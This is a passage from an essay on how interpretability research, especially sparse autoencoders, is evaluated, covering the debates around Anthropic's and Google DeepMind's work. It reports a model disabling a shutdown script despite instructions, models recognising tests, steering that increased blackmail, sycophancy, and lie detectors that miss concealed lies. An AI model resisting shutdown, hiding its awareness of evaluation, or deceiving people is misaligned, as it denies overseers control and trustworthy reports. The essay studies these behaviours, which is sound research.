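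His list also includes useful achievements that do not require interpretation. He remarked that the fourth and fifth would not really be interpretability, because an SAE could improve fine-tuning or block unwanted abilities without anybody understanding what its latents meant.

### Selected examples and missing baselines

Casper called the paper "full of brilliant experiments and interesting insights" but objected that it relied on selected examples and "streetlight" demonstrations. The term refers to the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. Researchers who first find a clear latent and then show that it steers the model have chosen a task that they already know the method can do. Casper also complained that Anthropic had not compared SAEs with other methods or cited earlier work on interpretability illusions, such as the BERT study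 by Bolukbasi and colleagues.

Casper also asked whether Anthropic's agenda was better explained by "safety washing", or presenting research as safety work for the sake of reputation. As an example of the harm, he pointed to a policy memo claiming that advances in AI had resolved the "black box" problem. Cody Rushing replied in the comments that Anthropic had been clear that the problem was far from solved, and Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, blamed the investment firm behind the memo. Casper accepted these points as basically fair, though he thought headline claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contributed to the misunderstanding. His methodological complaint doesn't depend on motive, because a missing baseline weakens the evidence even if everyone involved is sincere.

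Some readers also thought the methodological complaint was too harsh. Chris_Leong argued that finding out whether SAEs work on larger models was important because they might have worked better or worse there, and because independent researchers could run many of the experiments Casper wanted but not the test on larger models. He added that he would be more inclined to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress within a year on testing how robust its approach was.

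This is a good defence of the paper as research. A method that fails on large models can't help anyone audit them, so the experiment could have ruled SAEs out. The SAEs passed, which removed one objection to them but gave no reason to think they are useful. Google DeepMind's team later said much the same about its own work on scaling.

Zack_M_Davis asked why the steering examples didn't count as a practical task. He thought that steering with features an SAE had learned without labels might avoid some failures of training on human feedback. Casper answered that the examples were good and were why he had marked the third prediction as met. To meet the sixth or tenth, Anthropic would have had to fix a list of edits in advance, for instance from a published study of model editing, and compare SAEs with other ways of making those edits.

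He admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult because an SAE needs so much computing power before anyone can make the first edit. One could spread this cost over the number of edits, $N$:

$$\text{cost per edit} = \frac{C_{\text{SAE}}}{N} + c$$

Here $C_{\text{SAE}}$ measures the resources used to train the SAE, and $c$ measures those used to find and apply each edit. An SAE could therefore be a poor choice for fixing one fault but a reasonable one for fixing thousands.

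Other commenters shared Casper's concerns. Aaron_Scher asked whether adjusting the latents for sycophancy (flattering the user) changed the model's score on sycophancy benchmarks. He also found a passage clearly about dangerous AI that only weakly activated the latent for that concept. He said he had picked this example himself, but it made him doubt that anyone could use such latents as alarms with a sensible threshold. Ryan Greenblatt found the work useful but overrated. He thought ruling out deception by reading through a model's features would need far more precise results, and he preferred small applications that worked.

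### What has happened since

In August 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team described evaluations of its learned features in *Circuits Updates*. These addressed how interpretable the features were, not whether they helped with a task. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) came closer to what Casper had asked for with the blind auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They fixed the target in advance and hid it from the investigators. Nanda commented that such games seemed to be among the best tests so far of how useful different techniques are.

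In 2025, AxBench made the comparison that was missing from the steering examples and found that prompting and fine-tuning both steered better than SAEs. Later that year, the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved a real problem by changing the model's activations. But according to Google DeepMind, the best method was a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The team says that in 2024 it would have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier. Without a comparison, the audit could have been mistaken for a success of SAEs.

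On Manifold, people bet on whether at least eight of Casper's ten achievements would be public by 26 May 2025, for a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet or better. The question resolved to "no" in June. This is weak evidence, because the person who set the question invited objections and then presumed the answer, without publishing a review of the literature. Three achievements already counted, so the answer would still have been "no" if researchers had managed four of the other seven.

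### Google DeepMind's change of programme

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measures progress on practical tasks. Nanda also presented this approach in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

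The team was acting partly out of disappointment. SAEs still left a significant share of the activations unexplained, with no sign that this would end. Other parts of a network also compensate when researchers remove a component, which makes ablation results harder to interpret. Models had begun to act over many steps and use tools, so there was much more computation to explain. The successes the team could point to, such as finding that a model plans ahead, had come from partial understanding. Models had also started to show behaviour worth investigating, such as recognising when they are being tested, so researchers had better tasks to work on than a few years before.

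The team wants to judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error", a claim it expected to be especially controversial. Researchers could still pursue a complete account of a network, but they would have to show along the way that their partial account lets them do or predict something.

This standard still allows a project to begin with curiosity. The team suggests exploring for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, before looking for a task. The task can be a prediction about what an intervention will do, and researchers may choose it after the insight. The team does not accept validation stated only in interpretability's own terms. It considers "this latent is causally meaningful and seems to represent awareness of tests" worse evidence than "steering with this vector, made from prompts about tests, increases blackmail". Only the second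 describes a change in behaviour that someone with no interest in latents could check.

The team also tells researchers to try the simplest method first, which can mean not studying a network's internals at all. It had found that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing its maths problems took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. This answered their question, so they investigated no further. The result was a success for a team whose aim is safety, but it revealed very little about how the model weighs conflicting instructions.

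### Whether a useful method can prove it now

The second premise is more doubtful. A method might need years of work before it helps with anything, and its developers might not be able to say what it will be good for. One commenter on the DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world. David Bau recounts in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) that when he was asked for his opinion of the post at a workshop, he responded with the story of Venetian glassmaking. He argues that nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful insights, so researchers should follow their curiosity.

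Potts offers examples from AI itself. In 2013, two researchers used a new method of attributing a network's output to its input to find an image classifier that beat the existing ones. The discovery of induction heads, which language models use to continue patterns from earlier in a text, later helped others design better models of a different type. Studies of how models represent word positions led to methods that let them handle much longer texts.

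These cases show that analysis can be useful indirectly, and that a demand for immediate results would have undervalued some of it. They are weaker evidence for the structured methods discussed here, because Potts also counts informal analysis based on intuition and trial and error as interpretability. He also encourages researchers by listing fields once considered irrelevant, such as number theory before modern encryption. To estimate how often obscure fields become useful, one would also need to count those that never did.

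An early idea can also inspire useful work without being correct. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 account of how certain layers of language models act as a memory, which motivated later methods for editing facts. Successful edits would not prove such an account right, because Hase and colleagues found that edits worked at almost every layer they tried.

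Google DeepMind concedes that aiming for quick results may mean missing some breakthroughs, and its team members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs. But it argues that long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, which researchers complete faster when they get feedback. Scientists can persevere with a bad idea as easily as with a good one. The team thinks that most people in the field already favour curiosity-driven work, so the next researcher would do more good by choosing a pragmatic project. This claim is about how to divide the field's effort, so one could accept it and still agree with Bau that some researchers should ignore it.

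Failure on a task can also mislead, because the task may test something the method's supporters never claimed it could do. Marks made this objection to the probing experiments, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten the alternatives. The second premise is therefore too strong as a general rule. It is reasonable for a method whose supporters say it can help with today's problems, but less so for one at an early stage. In either case, a method may be useful even if no one has yet shown that it is, so funders still have to guess how likely untested work is to succeed.

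Even Potts's defence of interpretability is modest on safety. In August 2025 he wrote that he had no success story to offer there. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, OpenAI found the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and standing instructions. As far as the public knew, no analysis of the model's internals played a part. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would invest mainly in behavioural testing for now and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came shortly afterwards, is the closest example to the kind of success he was looking for.

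### How a practical task can be gamed

Practical tasks are open to the same criticism as reconstruction error. They are also proxies for something researchers can't test directly, so Goodhart's law applies to their scores. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that detector A catches every lie that comes with an admission and no others, while detector B catches 70% of both kinds. If a share $e$ of the lies come with an admission, and one ignores false alarms, the scores are:

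$$\text{score}_A = e, \qquad \text{score}_B = 0.7$$

On a benchmark where $e$ is 0.95, detector A catches 95% of the lies and detector B catches 70%. If a more careful model makes admissions in only 10% of its lies, A catches 10% of them and B still catches 70%. Using the benchmark to improve the detectors would make this problem worse. Catching an extra 1% of the lies with admissions raises the score 19 times as much as catching an extra 1% of those without, so researchers who follow the score will spend their time on lies with admissions, even if they don't intend to cheat.

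In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, but did not make it more likely to attempt blackmail. A researcher who measured only how often the model mentioned the test would have concluded that these vectors had removed its awareness of the test, when they may only have stopped the mentions. But if researchers searched for the vector that produced the most misbehaviour, they might find one that causes misbehaviour directly rather than by suppressing test awareness. Jack Lindsey, who led the work at Anthropic, therefore wanted to optimise only how well the steering suppressed test awareness, and to measure the rate of misbehaviour without optimising for it.

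The same precaution helped in another study. Researchers working with the DeepMind team found SAE latents that seemed to track whether a model knew facts about a person or thing. Steering with these latents made the model invent answers when it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or claim ignorance about simple questions. The team notes that there are many ways to find a vector that changes how often a model says it doesn't know. But it found this result convincing because the researchers had identified the latents without reference to whether the model refused to answer.

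To guard against gaming, Google DeepMind recommends that researchers regularly ask how a task could diverge from the real goal, what they would miss by looking only at its score, and what happens on different data. If the task no longer tracks the goal, they should change it or choose another. When no adequate task exists yet, the team would usually wait. For instance, it thinks it would be reasonable to delay work on lie detection until there are better examples of models lying of their own accord.

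This answer is sensible, but it does not remove the problem. Researchers still have to judge whether a task tracks a goal they can't observe, and they can only test for kinds of lie they have thought of. But they are better placed than they were with reconstruction error. Someone who doubts the lie detector can collect lies without admissions and show that it misses them. The DeepMind team never found a comparable way to work out how useful an SAE with a given reconstruction error would be.

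### Whether scores displace understanding

Someone who understood how the lie detector worked could have predicted its failure before anyone had collected a careful lie, which is one reason to worry about a standard that leaves out understanding. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh (2026) imagines two scoreboards, one for what researchers learn about a model and one for how much they improve a chosen measure. Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to keep both, but Yogesh expects the second to take over because an improved number is easy to recognise as progress. Researchers who study a model's internals also have to outperform rivals who skip that extra work, so the projects that survive will be the ones that did so, whether or not they taught anyone anything.

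Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. Anthropic itself says that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that the description may include things the activation doesn't contain. Yogesh argues that the method therefore explains little and might also fail as a safety monitor. He wants researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the measure.

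The choice is less stark than Yogesh suggests, because Google DeepMind counts making a correct prediction about a model as a task and distinguishes between contributions to method and contributions to understanding. Researchers who propose a method have to compare it with others, but those who report a finding about a model mainly need to show that it is true. The team doesn't think it very important whether another method could have found the same thing. This removes much of the unfair competition that Yogesh describes. But the team also requires such findings to be relevant to safety, and it thinks that most useful contributions today are to method. A true account of how a model represents grammar would have little place in its programme, so Yogesh's worry about what gets left out is justified.

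Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask for understanding of a kind that people can use. They want claims about a network's mechanisms to meet three conditions:

- A claim should be falsifiable, so that someone who uses it to repair a fault can find out whether it was wrong.
- It should be reproducible, which includes holding up on unfamiliar inputs, so that an apparent flaw in the model's reasoning is not just noise.
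- It should be predictive, so that researchers can anticipate failures nobody has seen.

They illustrate the second condition with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as "el doctor", the masculine form. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, a neuron that makes the model choose "el" could equally well be detecting doctors or men. If it detects doctors, the model is assuming a person's gender from their job, but if it detects men, the neuron is no evidence of bias. Only sentences that separate the two, such as one about a man with another job, can show which it detects. Whether the model is biased is a practical question that depends on the answer, so here a test of understanding is also a test of usefulness.

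Lee and colleagues think many current interpretations fall short. Intervening on a supposed feature often affects several behaviours at once, or changes the output for one input but not for a similar one. Several features may also seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them.

### Specifying the task

Researchers who agree to use practical tasks can still run ones that show nothing. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Jessica Hullman complains that calls for "concrete" tasks rarely say what one is. She proposes that researchers define a task by what the person doesn't know (the state $s$), what they can do (the action $a$), what they get to see (the signal $v$), and how each combination of action and state scores, $u(a,s)$. They also need to know how signals and states occur together in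 the data. The most that the signal could be worth is then:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[u(a,s)\mid v\right]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[u(a,s)\right]$$

The first term is the expected score of an ideal reasoner who sees the signal, and the second is the highest expected score possible without the signal.

In Hullman's example, an auditor has to decide whether a model's training data included toxic comments. She sees a prompt, the model's answer and the labels of the most active SAE latents. Suppose half of the models had toxic training data, so a guess is right 50% of the time. If an ideal reasoner could reach only 54% accuracy with this information, an auditor could gain at most four percentage points over guessing, and we would learn almost nothing about SAEs from a disappointing result. If the ideal reasoner could reach 95%, the same result would be strong evidence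 against SAEs or the way the auditor used them.

Hullman adds that swapping one explanation for another doesn't change this upper limit, because an explanation is computed from the model and can only help people extract information that is already there. This is correct if the signal includes everything used to compute the explanation. But an auditor who sees only prompts and answers could learn more from activations, since two models can produce the same answer through different computations.

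Hullman's framework also explains precisely why the lie detector failed. The benchmark and the real use have the same states, actions and scores, but the joint distribution of signals and states differs, so they are separate decision problems. Researchers can make a similar mistake with people by letting them work towards one scoring rule and then judging them by another. Hullman acknowledges that the framework can't determine which problem is worth studying.

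She also recommends asking people both what they would do and how likely they think each state is. If the auditor's estimate is good but her decision is bad, she learned from the explanation but failed to act on it. This partly keeps both of Yogesh's scoreboards, although it measures what the auditor believes about the training data, not whether she understands the network.

Orgad and colleagues take a less formal approach. They call interpretability work actionable if its findings guide decisions that people would not otherwise have made, towards some goal outside interpretability. The goal needn't be safety. One of their examples is a study that extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program, which human grandmasters could then learn. They rate work by how concretely it describes the action and how well it tests whether the action helps, and they end with a checklist:

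1. Define a specific problem that the research should eventually help to solve.
2. Identify who would act on the findings, such as developers, doctors or regulators.
3. State which decisions or interventions the findings make possible.
4. Carry out the proposed action where possible and measure its effects.
5. Test it in realistic settings, with large models and data that are not artificial.
6. Check that it beats standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning, works across models and settings, leaves unrelated abilities intact and gives explanations that its audience can use.

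The last three items require more than describing a possible use. The sixth is the hardest to satisfy because it includes the baselines that Casper found missing in 2024. Orgad and colleagues don't demand all this of every paper. They consider exploratory work essential, and reply to Bau that they want the field to track what its findings make possible, not to forbid findings with no immediate use.

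### Why poor habits persist

Researchers have known about these problems for years, as Casper pointed out in 2024 with citations going back to 2016. One reason they persist is cost. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 sets of tools on 56 models, with 16 runs each:

$$13 \times 56 \times 16 = 11{,}648 \text{ audits}$$

They also had to train the 56 models first. By contrast, a researcher with a new SAE can compute its reconstruction error from activations she already has, and can print a few clear latents with almost no extra work. A team that wants to run a practical test may also lack access to the most capable models, because their developers seldom release the weights.

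The lack of ground truth also makes bad evaluations harder to notice. The next person to use a poor image classifier will notice that it is poor, but a wrong label on a latent may never cause anyone trouble, particularly if nobody uses the latent. Orgad and colleagues observe that machine learning in general has benchmarks on which a new method must show an improvement, whereas interpretability has no agreed signal of success.

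Without one, researchers can choose their own measures, and some will make a useless method look good by chance. Suppose that a method has no real advantage, and that each measure has a 5% chance of wrongly showing one. With eight independent measures, the chance that at least one does so is:

$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 34\%$$

A paper that reports only that measure will look like a success, and readers can't tell how many others the researchers tried. Researchers also often compare interpretability methods only with one another, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". A team can then claim the best result on a task even though a simple prompt would have done better.

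Peer review does little to correct this. All four of the NeurIPS papers that Casper criticised in 2023 had passed it. He later noted that Anthropic doesn't submit its interpretability papers to peer review, which he thought would normally catch some of the problems he described. According to Orgad and colleagues, reviewers accept papers for their novel methods without asking for an application, and may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

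Researchers' tastes have the same effect. Google DeepMind's team says it is biased towards complicated methods that are satisfying to work on, and that this often leads to poor decisions. Simple baselines are dull to build, and a researcher who builds one well may find that her own method was unnecessary.
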